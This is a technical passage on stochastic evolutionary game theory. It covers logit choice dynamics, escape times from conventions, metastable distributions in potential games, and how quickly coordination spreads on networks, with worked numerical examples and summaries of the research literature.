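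Hwang and Rey-Bellet apply their method to bargaining between two populations. Each player claims a share of a fixed sum, and both get their claims if these are compatible and nothing otherwise. Under logit choice, the long-run convention, or customary division, is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If agents experiment only with divisions that would benefit their own side, the long-run division is more equal. Under ordinary logit choice, some transitions away from equal division start with mistakes by the side that loses from the change, and these agents would not make those mistakes.

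### Excursions before escape

Before it escapes, a population makes many large excursions that fail. In the running game with 100 agents and β = 5, the birth-death formula gives the mean wait from all-B until the number of A players first reaches a given level:

| A players reached | Mean wait, in units of time | Excursions this large per escape |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 126 | 1.5 billion |
| 10 | 98,000 | 1.9 million |
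| 15 | 43 million | 4,200 |
| 20 | 4.1 billion | 45 |
| Escape to an even split | 184 billion | 1 |

The last column is the mean escape time divided by the mean wait for each level, so an excursion counts only once, even if the population crosses the level several times before it returns to all-B.

Collet, Martínez and Méléard (2026), in *Threatening excursions in large population quasi-stationary birth and death systems*, prove results on how such excursions are distributed over time. They study one or more species whose numbers fluctuate around a stable equilibrium until all die out. A parameter K sets the typical population size. Ordinary fluctuations are of order √K, and excursions of order K are exponentially rare.

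To count the excursions, they choose a region around the equilibrium and divide time into windows that are long compared with an excursion but short compared with the wait for the next one. A window counts once if the process is outside the region at any moment during it. This avoids counting the many brief crossings of the region's edge within one excursion as separate excursions.

As K grows, the number of windows with an excursion approaches a Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that occur independently at a constant rate. The wait for the first excursion, suitably scaled, becomes exponentially distributed. The time between excursions is exponentially longer for a larger region, so the process leaves the smaller region many times between two exits from the larger one.

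The theorem is about species that can die out rather than strategies in a population of fixed size, but the reason for the Poisson pattern applies to both. After a failed excursion, the population returns to the attractor, and the excursion stops affecting its state long before the next one of similar size. For the 100 agents above, the number of excursions to 15 A players in 43 million units of time should therefore be roughly Poisson with mean one. About 37 percent of such periods would have no excursions, another 37 percent would have exactly one, and the rest would have two or more.

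A large excursion is therefore weak evidence that an escape is about to happen. When the number of A players reaches 15, the chance that the population escapes before returning to all-B is about 1 in 4,200. Even at 20, three-quarters of the way to the boundary, the chance is only about 1 in 45.

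## Potential games and the time to reach the long-run distribution

With three or more strategies, the stationary distribution usually has no formula. Potential games under logit choice are the main exception. In a potential game, when any one agent switches strategy, the change in that agent's payoff equals the change in a single function Φ, called the potential, which is the same for all agents. Drivers choosing between congested roads play such a game, as do agents coordinating with their neighbors on a network.

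The state in this section is a strategy profile, which lists every agent's strategy instead of only the share of agents using each strategy. A population of 100 agents with two strategies has 101 population states but 2¹⁰⁰ profiles. Profiles are necessary when agents have different neighbors.

### The stationary distribution

Take two profiles x and y that differ only in agent i's strategy. The next revision takes the population from x to y with probability

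P(x, y) = (1/N) × exp(βuᵢ(y)) / Σ exp(βuᵢ(z)),

where uᵢ is agent i's payoff and the sum runs over all the profiles that agent i can choose between. The move back from y to x has the same sum in its denominator, so the sums cancel in the ratio:

P(x, y) / P(y, x) = exp(β[uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)]) = exp(β[Φ(y) − Φ(x)]).

Now give each profile the weight

π(x) = exp(βΦ(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the weights add up to one. Then π(x)P(x, y) = π(y)P(y, x) for every pair of profiles, which is detailed balance. Each pair exchanges equal amounts of probability, so no profile's weight changes and π is the stationary distribution. Ferraioli and Ventre, in *Metastability of the Logit Dynamics for Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games*, credit this result to Blume's 1993 paper *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*. (They define Φ with the opposite sign, so their weights are exp(−βΦ).)

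In the running game, Φ is twice the number of pairs who both play A, plus the number of pairs who both play B, all divided by N − 1. For large N this is N(3x²/2 − x) plus a constant. The weight of a population state is the weight of one of its profiles times the number of profiles with that share of A players. Taking logarithms gives −NS(x), the landscape from the two-strategy case.

As β grows, the distribution concentrates on the profiles with the highest potential, which need not be the ones with the highest payoffs. In Stag Hunt, where hunting hare yields 2 and a successful stag hunt yields 3, all-hare has higher potential than all-stag.

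### A two-agent example

Suppose only two agents play the running game. At β = 3 the stationary distribution is as follows:

| Profile | Potential | Weight before scaling | Long-run share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 2 | e⁶ = 403 | 0.948 |
| Both play B | 1 | e³ = 20 | 0.047 |
| One of each (two profiles) | 0 | 1 each | 0.005 in total |

The mixing time is defined as before, with a distance of 1/4, but counted in revisions and from the worst starting profile.

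When both agents play B, the next revision changes the profile with probability b = 1/(1 + e^β). When both play A, the probability is a = 1/(1 + e^(2β)). From a mismatched profile, the agents coordinate on A or B with nearly equal probability, depending on which agent revises first. If both start with B, the distance to the stationary distribution shrinks by a factor of exactly 1 − (a + b)/2 at every revision after the first. The mixing time is therefore 54 revisions at β = 3 and 1,117 at β = 6. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, by Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, treats two-player coordination games in general and gives a mixing time of order 1/b, which here is of order e^β.

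### The bottleneck argument

For larger games, there is a simple lower bound. Let R be a set of profiles with at most half of the stationary weight. Its bottleneck ratio is

B(R) = Σ π(x)P(x, y) / π(R), summing over x in R and y outside R.

B(R) is the probability that the next revision takes the population out of R, if the population starts from the stationary distribution restricted to R. The probability that the population has left R after t revisions is at most t × B(R). The stationary distribution puts at least half its weight outside R, so the population's distribution can be within 1/4 of the stationary one only if the population has left R with probability at least 1/4. The mixing time is therefore at least 1/(4B(R)).

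With two agents who both play B, B(R) is b, and the bound is 5.3 revisions at β = 3. The bound is about a tenth of the true mixing time but grows with β at the same exponential rate.

For a birth-death chain, 1/B(R) is the mean time for a single step up, which was the starting point of the exact escape formula. With 50 agents at β = 5, the step from 13 to 14 A players takes 19 million revisions on average, so mixing takes at least 4.8 million. The actual mixing time is about 150 million revisions, because the population must get well past the boundary after crossing it.

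### Bounds for whole classes of games

Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*, prove upper bounds too. Let ΔΦ be the difference between the highest and lowest potential in a game where each agent has at most m strategies. The mixing time is then at most

2mN × e^(βΔΦ) × (ln 4 + βΔΦ + N ln m) revisions.

The bound holds at every β, but it can be far too high. A sharper result for large β uses the barrier ζ. Moving from one profile to another with at least as high a potential may require the potential to fall below its starting value along the way. The required fall for a pair of profiles is the fall on the path that keeps it smallest, and ζ is the largest required fall over all such pairs. For a fixed game with a positive ζ, the mixing time grows like e^(βζ), and Auletta and colleagues prove this with upper and lower bounds.

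In the running game with average payoffs, ΔΦ is about 2N/3 and ζ is about N/6, which is the familiar logit resistance to leaving all-B. For 50 agents at β = 5, the general bound is about 10⁷⁸ revisions and e^(βζ) is about 7 × 10¹⁸, while the actual figure is 1.5 × 10⁸. Most of the gap between e^(βζ) and the actual figure again comes from entropy.

A high β concentrates the stationary distribution near the highest potential, but agents take longer to reach that distribution. Suppose a designer wants ten agents with two strategies each to be within a tenth of ΔΦ of the maximum with 90 percent probability. In the worst case this requires βΔΦ of about 92, which makes the factor e^(βΔΦ) about 10⁴⁰. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) derives a finite-time convergence guarantee for potential games in general, and notes that the few earlier guarantees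 needed extra assumptions about the game.

If every agent has a dominant strategy, one that is a best reply whatever the others do, the mixing time stays bounded as β grows. A revising agent then picks its dominant strategy with probability at least 1/m at any β. The bound follows from a coupling argument, in which two copies of the population start from different profiles and the same agent revises in both with the same random number. Once every agent has revised, there is a chance of at least m^(−N) that each picked its dominant strategy at its latest revision in both copies. If so, the copies are identical from then on. This gives a mixing time of order at most m^N × N ln N for every β, and the argument does not require a potential.

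The bound is independent of β but exponential in N, and Auletta and colleagues show that some games come close to it. In their example, everyone gets 0 if all agents play strategy 0, and otherwise everyone gets −1. Strategy 0 is dominant, but an agent gains from it only if all the others already play it. If two or more agents play something else, nobody can gain by switching alone. The profile is then a Nash equilibrium, and revising agents choose at random. With ten agents, two strategies and β above 7, the population spends most of its time at all-0 in the long run, but the bottleneck bound shows that mixing takes at least 256 revisions. Each additional agent doubles this lower bound, provided β is high enough for all-0 to keep most of the long-run weight. Mixing is slow because the population must reach a single profile by random moves across a plateau of the potential, rather than because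 it must climb out of a valley.

The learning process mixes much faster in many games with dominant strategies. In a prisoner's dilemma with g = l, defecting gains the same amount whatever the opponent does, so the agents' choices are independent and mixing takes on the order of N ln N revisions.

### Coordination on networks

Auletta and colleagues next place the agents on a network, where each plays a coordination game with every neighbor and receives the sum of the payoffs. Summing the payoffs instead of averaging them changes how the results depend on N. In a complete network, where all agents are neighbors, a lone deviator among 20 agents loses 19 times as much as in a single match, so at a fixed β agents respond more sharply to payoffs as the population grows.

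Suppose a match pays 1 and a mismatch 0. For large β, the mixing time grows like e^(βζ), with these barriers:

| Network | ζ with summed payoffs | ζ with average payoffs | Summed payoffs, 20 agents | Average payoffs, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | about N²/4 | about N/4 | 100 | 5.3 |
| Ring | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The N² in the exponent for the complete network therefore comes from the payoff scale. With average payoffs, the exponent is proportional to N, as in the rest of the theory.

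On a ring, a lone deviator loses both of its matches, which lowers the potential by 2. Each of its neighbors then has one neighbor of each kind and is indifferent, so the patch of deviators can grow without any further loss. The size of the ring does not affect the barrier. Auletta and colleagues prove that at any β the mixing time is at most of order e^(2β) × N ln N revisions and at least of order e^(2β). All-B on a ring can thus be a quasi-equilibrium in β but not in N. (The spread of a strategy through local groups is a subject of the next section.)

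For an arbitrary network, the analysis uses the cutwidth χ. When the agents are arranged in a line, some number of links crosses each gap between neighbors. The cutwidth is the smallest possible value, over all arrangements, of the largest of these numbers. It is 2 for a ring and about N²/4 for a complete network. If the agents switch from B to A one at a time, in the order of an arrangement that achieves this minimum, at most χ links join agents with different strategies at any moment, which limits the loss of potential.

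Let δ_A and δ_B be what an agent gains by matching an A player and a B player, respectively, and let δ_A be at least as large as δ_B. With summed payoffs, the mixing time is at most

2N³ × e^(χ(δ_A + δ_B)β) × (Nδ_Aβ + 1) revisions.

When the payoff from a match is 1, the exponent is 4β for the ring and about βN²/2 for the complete network, twice the true value in both cases.

### Distributions that last long enough

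When mixing takes longer than anyone will observe, the stationary distribution does not describe the population. Auletta and colleagues therefore look for distributions that describe it in the meantime. They call a distribution μ (ε, T)-metastable if a population that starts from μ has a distribution within ε of μ at every time t from 0 to T:

‖μPᵗ − μ‖ ≤ ε for 0 ≤ t ≤ T.

Here ε is a distance, not a mistake rate, and the double bars denote the same distance as in the mixing time. The pseudo-mixing time of μ from a set of starting profiles is the first time at which the population's distribution is within ε of μ, whichever profile in the set it started from. A useful μ has a short pseudo-mixing time and a large T. This definition counts the probability of escape as part of ε, unlike the definition of a quasi-stationary distribution.

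If a set R has a small bottleneck ratio B(R), the stationary distribution restricted to R changes slowly. It moves by a distance of exactly B(R) in one revision, and by at most T × B(R) in T revisions. If B(R) is one in a million, the distribution stays within 0.01 of where it started for at least 10,000 revisions.

With two agents at β = 6, the distribution that puts all its weight on both playing B is (1/4, 101)-metastable. If the agents start with different strategies, one revision leads to a nearly even mixture of "both play A" and "both play B". This mixture also lasts at least 101 revisions, although the stationary distribution puts 99.8 percent of its weight on both playing A. An observer who knows the starting profile can therefore choose among three distributions to predict the population's behavior well before it mixes.

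For larger populations, Auletta and colleagues study a complete network of N agents where a match pays 1, a mismatch pays −1 and agents sum their payoffs. If β exceeds c ln N/N, the distribution concentrated on either unanimous profile is (1/N, N^(c−2))-metastable. For large enough c, the population gets close to one of these distributions within N⁴ revisions if one strategy starts with a large enough lead. At the lowest β allowed, a lead of about √N agents is enough.

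With average payoffs, this condition means that rationality has to grow like ln N. At a fixed rationality, some agents in a large population are always making mistakes, so no single profile can describe it for long. Ferraioli and Ventre cover most of the remaining cases by showing that metastable distributions exist whenever β exceeds c/N for a constant c above 1, which corresponds to a fixed rationality with average payoffs. Each distribution covers all the profiles in which a given strategy has the majority. From a start near an even split, the population quickly approaches a mixture of the two distributions, weighted by its chances of ending up with each majority.

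For coordination on a ring, Auletta and colleagues find metastable distributions for every starting profile when β grows faster than ln N. With the running game's payoffs, the distribution concentrated on all-B stays accurate to within ε for εe^(2β) revisions, and the distribution concentrated on all-A does so for εe^(4β) revisions.

### Which potential games have them

Ferraioli and Ventre ask whether potential games in general have metastable distributions. They consider a sequence of games with more and more agents, and call it asymptotically well-behaved at a given β if there are a polynomial p and a function q that grows faster than any polynomial such that, for all large N, every set L of profiles satisfies

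B(L) ≥ 1/p(N) or B(L) ≤ 1/q(N).

Every set must therefore be either easy or hard to leave, with a gap between the two. They prove that, in such a sequence, the population gets within any fixed distance ε of a metastable distribution in polynomial time from every starting profile, and that this distribution lasts longer than any polynomial in N. Such a lifetime need not be exponential, since N^(ln N) grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than e^(cN) for any positive c.

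The theorem covers values of β high enough to make mixing slower than polynomial, but not so high that β times the largest change in the potential from a single switch grows faster than a polynomial. The upper limit is needed because agents with very high β almost always play best replies, and in some potential games no fast way to reach a pure Nash equilibrium is known.

The definition is meant to exclude games whose behavior changes so erratically with N that a set's escape time cannot be classed as either polynomial or longer. Taken literally, it excludes much more, including the running game with average payoffs at β = 5. In that game, we can add to the all-B basin one profile from the A side whose weight is about N^(−j) times the basin's. The population leaves the basin extremely rarely but leaves the extra profile almost at once, so the bottleneck ratio of the combined set is of order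 N^(−j). Since such a profile exists for every power j, no choice of p and q leaves a gap.

Ferraioli and Ventre acknowledge that some simple games outside the definition also have long-lived metastable distributions. For specific games they use a more flexible condition, which requires a collection of sets that are hard to leave but within which the population mixes quickly. Each set has a core, and a population that starts there is likely to mix within the set before leaving it. A population that starts outside every core soon reaches one. These requirements resemble the two conditions for a quasi-equilibrium, fast settling and slow escape, but add a rule for starting points near the edge of a set.

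In one example, a congestion game, 20 drivers choose between a road that always takes 9.5 minutes and one that takes as many minutes as it has drivers. Any profile with nine drivers on the second road is a strict equilibrium, and there are 167,960 ways to choose the nine. At high β the number of drivers on the second road is nearly always nine, but a given set of nine lasts for a time of order e^(β/2). The distribution over the share of drivers on each road therefore settles long before the distribution over profiles does.

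### Noisy replicator dynamics on a sphere

The potential also gives escape times in models with a continuous state. In *Metastability in Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, Avrachenkov and Borkar (2018) add noise of strength σ to the replicator dynamic, in which the share using each strategy grows at a rate equal to that strategy's payoff minus the population's average payoff. They assume the payoffs are the slopes of a potential F(x). Each encounter between two agents contributes independent noise, so the variance for a group is proportional to its size times the size of the whole population.

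They then replace each share xᵢ by yᵢ = √xᵢ. The shares sum to one, so the squares of the yᵢ do too, and the state moves on a sphere. The replicator dynamic becomes motion straight uphill on F, and the noise becomes equally strong in every direction. Physicists call this combination a Langevin equation. The sphere has none of the edges or corners that complicated Foster and Young's original analysis of a noisy replicator dynamic.

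Let x\* be a stable equilibrium, and z the point on the edge of its basin where F is highest. As σ goes to zero, the mean exit time grows like

exp([F(x\*) − F(z)] / (2σ²)).

The running game has F = x² + (1 − x)²/2, which is 1/2 at all-B, 1/3 at the boundary and 1 at all-A. The exit time thus grows like e^(1/(12σ²)) from all-B and e^(1/(3σ²)) from all-A. At σ = 0.1, these factors are about 4,200 and 3 × 10¹⁴. The second exponent is four times the first, as under logit choice with vanishing noise, and the two models have the same exponents if 1/(2σ²) equals βN. (The paper's formula for the stationary distribution has 8σ² in place of 2σ², which does not fit its equations of motion.)

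In this model, a strategy that disappears can return. Converting the motion on the sphere back to shares adds a drift of σ²(1 − nxᵢ) to each share, where n is the number of strategies. Avrachenkov and Borkar omit this term from their equation for the shares. The term acts like a small mutation rate and is too weak to change the exponents.

### Without a potential

The formula exp(βΦ) applies only if the changes in the switching player's payoff add up to zero around every loop of switches. In Matching Pennies, the first player wins 1 from the second if their choices match and loses 1 if they differ. From any profile, one of the players gains 2 by switching, and four such switches bring them back to where they started. The gains add up to 8, so no potential exists.

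Under logit choice, each of the four profiles still has a long-run share of one quarter, but detailed balance fails. At β = 1, the next revision moves the players forward around the loop with probability 0.44 and backward with probability 0.06. In less symmetric games, the long-run shares depend on these circular flows, and Auletta and colleagues note that they generally have no simple closed form.

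Even a coordination game can fail to have a potential if agents on a network average their payoffs over different numbers of neighbors. Two neighbors then put different weights on the same match, so the gains and losses in payoff no longer cancel around a loop of strategy changes.

The bottleneck bound holds for any chain with a stationary distribution, but it is harder to evaluate without a formula for that distribution. The upper bounds for potential games rely on detailed balance, so they do not apply to chains without it.

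The derivation also assumes that agents revise one at a time. If two mismatched agents in the running game revise together, each tends to adopt the other's old strategy, and they remain mismatched. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012) studies what happens when all agents revise at once. For every game, it gives an upper bound on the mixing time that is exponential in the product of β and a measure of how much payoffs vary. As with single revisions, the mixing time grows exponentially with β in some games and has a bound independent of β in others.

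## When escape is quick

The all-B trap in the running game lasts because agents make few mistakes and because each of them responds to the whole population. If mistakes become frequent enough, or if agents respond only to a few neighbors, the population moves to A in a time that does not grow with N. (Shocks common to all agents can have the same effect, as in the Exit game.)

### Lifting the curve off the diagonal

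The rest points of the logit dynamic are where the curve L(x), the probability that a revising agent chooses A, meets the diagonal. At x = 0 the curve always lies above the diagonal, because a few agents choose A by mistake. When β is large, the curve stays close to zero until x is near 1/3, so it crosses below the diagonal at the B-side attractor and back above it at the boundary between the basins.

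As β falls, the left part of the curve rises and the two crossings approach each other. They merge when the curve just touches the diagonal, with the same height and the same slope:

L(x) = x and 3βx(1 − x) = 1.

The solution is x = 0.122 and β = 3.113. At this β, an agent in an all-B population picks A by mistake 4.3 percent of the time. For any smaller β, there is no B-side attractor, and the mean dynamic carries the population from all-B to the A side. At β = 3, a large population reaches an even split after about 16 units of time, whether it has ten thousand members or ten billion.

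Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, generalize this to games where a match on A pays 1 + α and a match on B pays 1. The running game has α = 1. They say that selection is fast if the expected time until a majority plays A has an upper limit that holds for every N. It is fast for every positive α when β is at most 2, and for larger β when

α > (e^(β−1) + 4 − e)/β − 2.

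The formula is a slight overestimate of the exact threshold, which comes from the same touching condition as above. The table gives both, with noise expressed as the probability of choosing A when everyone else plays B:

| Initial error rate | β | Payoff gain that suffices by the formula | Exact threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 9% | 5% |
| 5% | 2.9 | 81% | 74% |
| 2% | 3.9 | 296% | 290% |
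| 1% | 4.6 | 620% | 615% |

The proof first covers the mean dynamic, then extends the result to large finite populations using Benaïm and Weibull's bound. Kreindler and Young report typical waits of 20 to 50 revisions per agent at an initial error rate of about 5 percent.

Agents who see only part of the population escape more easily. Suppose each revising agent observes k randomly drawn others and makes a logit choice based on that sample. Kreindler and Young prove that selection is fast at any noise level if α > k − 2, because a single A player in the sample is enough to make A the better choice. With samples of two, the running game has no trap at any β. At β = 5, a large population reaches an even split in about six units of time, whereas a population of only 100 would take 184 billion units if the agents knew the exact share playing A.

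### Slow passage below the threshold

Just below the critical β, a narrow gap separates the curve from the diagonal. The share playing A changes at a speed equal to this gap, so it changes slowly near x = 0.122, and the population can seem to have settled there.

Let d be the distance of β below its critical value, and y the distance of x from 0.122. Near the gap the mean dynamic is approximately

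dy/dt = 0.068d + 3.53y².

The first term is the width of the gap and the second comes from the curvature of L. Integrating across the gap gives a passage time of about 6.4/√d, which is 20 units at d = 0.1, 64 at d = 0.01 and 203 at d = 0.001. Kreindler and Young prove an upper bound of the same form in terms of the payoff gain. As α approaches its threshold from above, their bound on the waiting time grows as the inverse square root of the distance to the threshold, and their simulations show the same rate.

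Comparing populations of different sizes would distinguish such a passage from a trap. An observer who watched a single population for 100 units could easily confuse the two. Below the threshold, a larger population hardly takes longer. At the threshold, the mean dynamic alone would never get past x = 0.122, but random fluctuations push the population through in about 4.5 × N^(1/3) units. A thousand agents need about 40 units and a million about 450. At β = 4, where there is a trap, going from 100 agents to 1,000 raises the wait from 88,000 units to about 6 × 10³⁷.

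The comparison is less clear just above the threshold. At β = 3.2 the B-side attractor exists, but the climb out of it is only 0.003 per agent. The exponential factor is about 20 for a population of 1,000, so the growth of the escape time with N becomes obvious only in populations of several thousand.

### Ellison's ring

Agents can also escape quickly even when they rarely make mistakes, if they interact only with their neighbors. Ellison's *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) compared uniform matching, where anyone can meet anyone, with agents arranged around a circle. Ellison and colleagues analyze a version in which one agent revises at a time. With probability 1 − ε, that agent plays a best reply to its two immediate neighbors, and with probability ε it plays the other strategy.

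In the running game, one A neighbor is enough to make A the best reply, since matching an A neighbor yields 2 and matching a B neighbor yields only 1. Two adjacent A players therefore both stay with A. The B players at either end of the pair also have an A neighbor, so they switch when they next revise, and the cluster grows by about two agents per unit of time. If an agent inside the cluster switches to B by mistake, its neighbors still have A players on their other side and stay with A. A cluster of B players shrinks because the agents at its ends have an A neighbor and switch to A when they revise.

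A cluster can start from a single mistake. A lone A player goes back to B if it revises before its neighbors do, but with probability 2/3 one of the neighbors revises first and joins it. New clusters therefore appear all around the ring at a rate of about 2ε/3 per agent and spread until they meet. When ε is small, the share still playing B after t units is roughly exp(−2εt²/3). Half the ring plays A after about 10 units at ε = 0.01 and about 30 at ε = 0.001.

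A longer ring has more places where clusters can start, so the escape time does not depend on N. Under uniform matching, where the number of mistakes needed grows with N, 100 agents with a 1 percent error rate stay near all-B for about 10⁴⁰ time units.

Ellison also considered rings where each agent responds to its k nearest neighbors on either side. An agent next to a long block of A players then has k neighbors playing A and k playing B. The block spreads if A is the best reply to this even split, a property called risk dominance. The initial block that mistakes must produce grows with k but does not depend on N.

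### Which networks are fast

Networks whose agents have the same number of neighbors can differ in how quickly A spreads. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, measure how hard it is for A to spread through a network by its tilted cutwidth. This is like the ordinary cutwidth, except that each agent who has switched to A reduces the count of links between A players and B players by an amount that increases with A's payoff advantage.

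As noise vanishes under logit choice, the time to reach all-A grows like e^(2βΓ), where Γ is the tilted cutwidth of the slowest part of the network, adjusted for its links to the rest. For several kinds of network, Montanari and Saberi determine how Γ changes with N, provided A's advantage is not too large in the last three cases:

| Network | Growth of Γ |
|---|---|
| Agents in a space of fixed dimension, with short links only | Bounded |
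| Grid with extra links that are mostly short | At least of order ln N / ln ln N |
| Grid with extra links that are often long | At least of order N |
| Random network where everyone has k neighbors | At least of order N |

On a two-dimensional grid, a rectangle of A players in the running game grows only through mistakes, since an agent next to the rectangle has only one A neighbor out of four. But if one agent next to a side switches to A by mistake, the adjacent agents along that side then have two A neighbors, and A spreads along the whole side. In the second kind of network, small, densely connected groups with few outside links keep playing B until the end.

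Long links slow the spread because they expose each agent to parts of the network that still play B. Such links speed up the spread of a disease, since one contact can pass it on, but an agent in a coordination game switches only after a large enough share of its neighbors has switched.

As the noise vanishes, all these times become very long, even when they do not grow with N. Young (2010), in *The Dynamics of Social Innovation*, keeps the noise positive and looks for groups that can sustain A on their own. A group is autonomous if, when everyone outside it is held at B, it spends nearly all its time with every member playing A as its noise vanishes. A spreads quickly if every agent belongs to an autonomous group of at most s members, for some s that does not depend on N. The groups adopt A in parallel, and any outsider who adopts A only makes it easier for a group to do the same.

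Under logit choice, the potential function determines these groups. In the running game, a link between two A players contributes 2 and a link between two B players contributes 1. A block of s neighbors on a ring has s − 1 internal links and two links to outsiders. Suppose the outsiders play B. The block's links contribute 2(s − 1) if it plays A and s + 1 if it plays B. A gives the higher total when s is at least 4, so every agent on a ring belongs to an autonomous group of four.

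In a random network where everyone has four neighbors, small groups rarely contain a closed loop. A connected group of s agents without loops has s − 1 internal links and 2s + 2 external ones. Playing A gives 2s − 2 and playing B gives 3s + 1, so no such group is autonomous, whatever its size. These groups could be autonomous only if A's payoff gain were above 2. This agrees with Young's general result that A spreads fast on any network where no agent has more than D neighbors if the gain is above D − 2.

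Young also requires the new strategy to last. The spread counts as complete only when a target share p of agents plays A and, at every later time, the probability that at least that share plays A is at least p. If β is too low, too many agents stray from A to meet this condition, but if β is too high, the first group takes exponentially long in β to adopt A.

With enough noise, the shape of the network no longer decides whether the spread is fast. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, let agents make a logit choice based on the share of their neighbors who play A. They prove that if the initial error rate is at least 5 percent and the payoff gain exceeds 83 percent, the wait for a majority has an upper limit that holds for every network without isolated agents. (Where agents have different numbers of neighbors, the majority is weighted by those numbers.)

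Their argument considers the worst way of distributing the A players. The share of revising agents who choose A is the average of L over the shares of A players that agents see among their neighbors. For a given overall share of A players, this average is lowest when some agents see only A and the rest see few A players or none. If this lowest average exceeds the overall share by at least μ whenever less than half the population plays A, the mean wait is at most 1/μ. For the running game at a 5 percent error rate, this bound is about 180 revisions per agent, or 76 if everyone has the same number of neighbors. The bound also applies to the random networks that trap a population when noise vanishes.

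Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019) extend this kind of bound to networks where influence can run in only one direction.

### A drift condition

These proofs use different techniques, and some models fit none of them. *Fast convergence in evolutionary models* offers a common method, a version of which gave the bound on fixation times under neutral drift. The method uses a nonnegative function V of the population state. If V falls by at least c/N per revision on average whenever the process is outside a target set, the mean time to reach the set is at most V(start)/c. Because V never drops below zero, the sum of its expected falls cannot exceed V(start). Each revision outside the target set contributes at least c/N to this sum, so the expected number of such revisions is at most N × V(start)/c.

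The bound holds for each N separately and does not require the mean dynamic. Ellison and colleagues use the term "fast convergence" only when the population also leaves the set slowly. The same drift just outside the set guarantees this slow exit if V changes smoothly and the process moves in small steps.

The hard part is finding V. The share of agents playing B is enough for two strategies under uniform matching, but the ring needs a different index. In an alternating pattern A, B, A, B, every agent wants to switch, so the expected share playing A hardly changes. The share with A as a best reply grows in this pattern but not in some others. Adding 3ε times the share playing A to the share with A as a best reply gives an index that always rises until nearly everyone has A as a best reply. From this index, Ellison and colleagues derive an upper limit of 2/ε² on the mean time until at least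 a share 1 − 4ε of the agents have A as a best reply. At ε = 0.01 the limit is 20,000 units, far above the 10 or so that half the ring needs, but it holds for every N above 2 and every starting state.

In their small-world example, agents stand on a circle, and each revising agent responds to its two immediate neighbors and to two agents drawn at random from the whole population. In the running game, A is the best reply if at least two of these four play it. Without mistakes, small clusters of A players shrink from the edges, so Ellison's argument for the ring does not apply. The number of possible states also grows too quickly with N for the usual mean-dynamic argument.

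Let x be the share playing A and y the probability that A is the best reply for the agent who revises. The expected change in x per revision is

[ε + (1 − 2ε)y − x]/N.

The value of y depends on where the A players are. When A is rare, y is lowest if the A players are isolated, in which case y = 5x² − 4x³. When A is common, y is lowest if they form a single block. Ellison and colleagues show that if ε is above 0.065, x rises in every arrangement up to x = 1 − 1.5ε. At ε = 0.065 the population converges quickly to states where more than 90 percent play A.

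The value 0.065 comes from another bottleneck. With 14 percent of the agents playing A, all of them isolated, the expected change is only about 0.0007/N, and the general bound allows a wait of more than 1,000 units. The actual wait is probably much shorter, since the A players would have to stay isolated for the worst case to persist. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it does not establish a trap at lower error rates.

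### What the noise costs

Noise that lets a population escape all-B also keeps some agents from playing A afterwards, and how many depends on the kind of mistake. In the running game under logit choice, with β just below its critical value, 99.8 percent of the population ends up playing A, because a mistake lowers an agent's payoff more when most agents play A than it does at all-B. If agents instead choose wrongly with a fixed probability under uniform matching, that probability must exceed one third to remove the trap, so fewer than two thirds of the population end up playing A.

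The result is also less clear-cut when the payoff gain is small. If a match on A had a payoff of 1.1 instead of 2, the trap would disappear only below β = 2.29, and at that point 13 percent of the population would still play B at the equilibrium where most play A. At β = 2, the figure would be 21 percent.

With more than two strategies, noise can prevent any strategy from reaching a majority. Ellison and colleagues study logit choice among m strategies that pay only when both players match. As noise grows and β goes to zero, each strategy's share approaches 1/m, so with three or more strategies the best one's share stays below one half. Their sufficient condition for fast convergence to a majority on the best strategy therefore holds only for a middle range of β. If matching on the three strategies pays 3, 1 and 1, this range runs from about 0.78 to 1.92. If the payoffs are too close together,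 no value of β satisfies the condition.

Noise in what agents observe can make escape quick with far fewer mistakes than noise in what they choose. In the example with samples of two, sampling removes the trap at β = 5, where almost nobody on the A side makes a mistake. Memory can have the same effect, as Ellison and colleagues show for agents who respond to their own recent matches and give more weight to the latest ones. If the weight falls by a third with each step back in time, the population in the running game converges quickly to states where a share of more than 1 − 1.2ε plays A, for any positive mistake probability ε. An agent who has just met an A player gives that match more than a third of the total weight, which is enough to make A the best reply.

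### Which regime real groups are in

Kreindler and Young point out that the noise in these models can represent differences in taste as well as mistakes. A large population behaves the same way if its members choose without error but have different fixed tastes for A and B, drawn from an extreme-value distribution. At the critical β of the running game, the standard deviation of these tastes is 0.41, compared with a payoff of 1 for matching on B. Many groups could plausibly be that diverse, but Kreindler and Young's 5 and 12 percent error rates are thresholds of the model, not estimates from observed behavior.

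*Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which people played Stag Hunt on a network of tight cliques and on a random one. Simulations had suggested that the cliques would reach the efficient outcome more often, but human players in cliques did not. The players did not always choose the best reply to their neighbors' last moves, and simulations with the rule they actually used matched the results. This is evidence against applying the ring argument directly to people, but not against the argument itself, which mainly requires A to be the best reply to an even split. The efficient choice in Stag Hunt often doesn't meet this requirement because it is riskier.

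*Behavioral alignment in social networks* measures time by the total number of strategy changes before the population reaches an equilibrium. By this measure, coordination takes longer in its simulations when networks are more clustered. This need not contradict the theory, because a strategy that spreads through the whole network requires many changes, even if they happen in parallel and each agent revises only a few times.

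Determining which regime a group is in would require a precise error rate, measured from choices with known payoff losses. The size of the group also matters. In the running game under logit choice and uniform matching, the trap remains at a 3 percent initial error rate, but 100 agents would escape it after roughly 200 units of time, while 1,000 agents would need about 500 billion.
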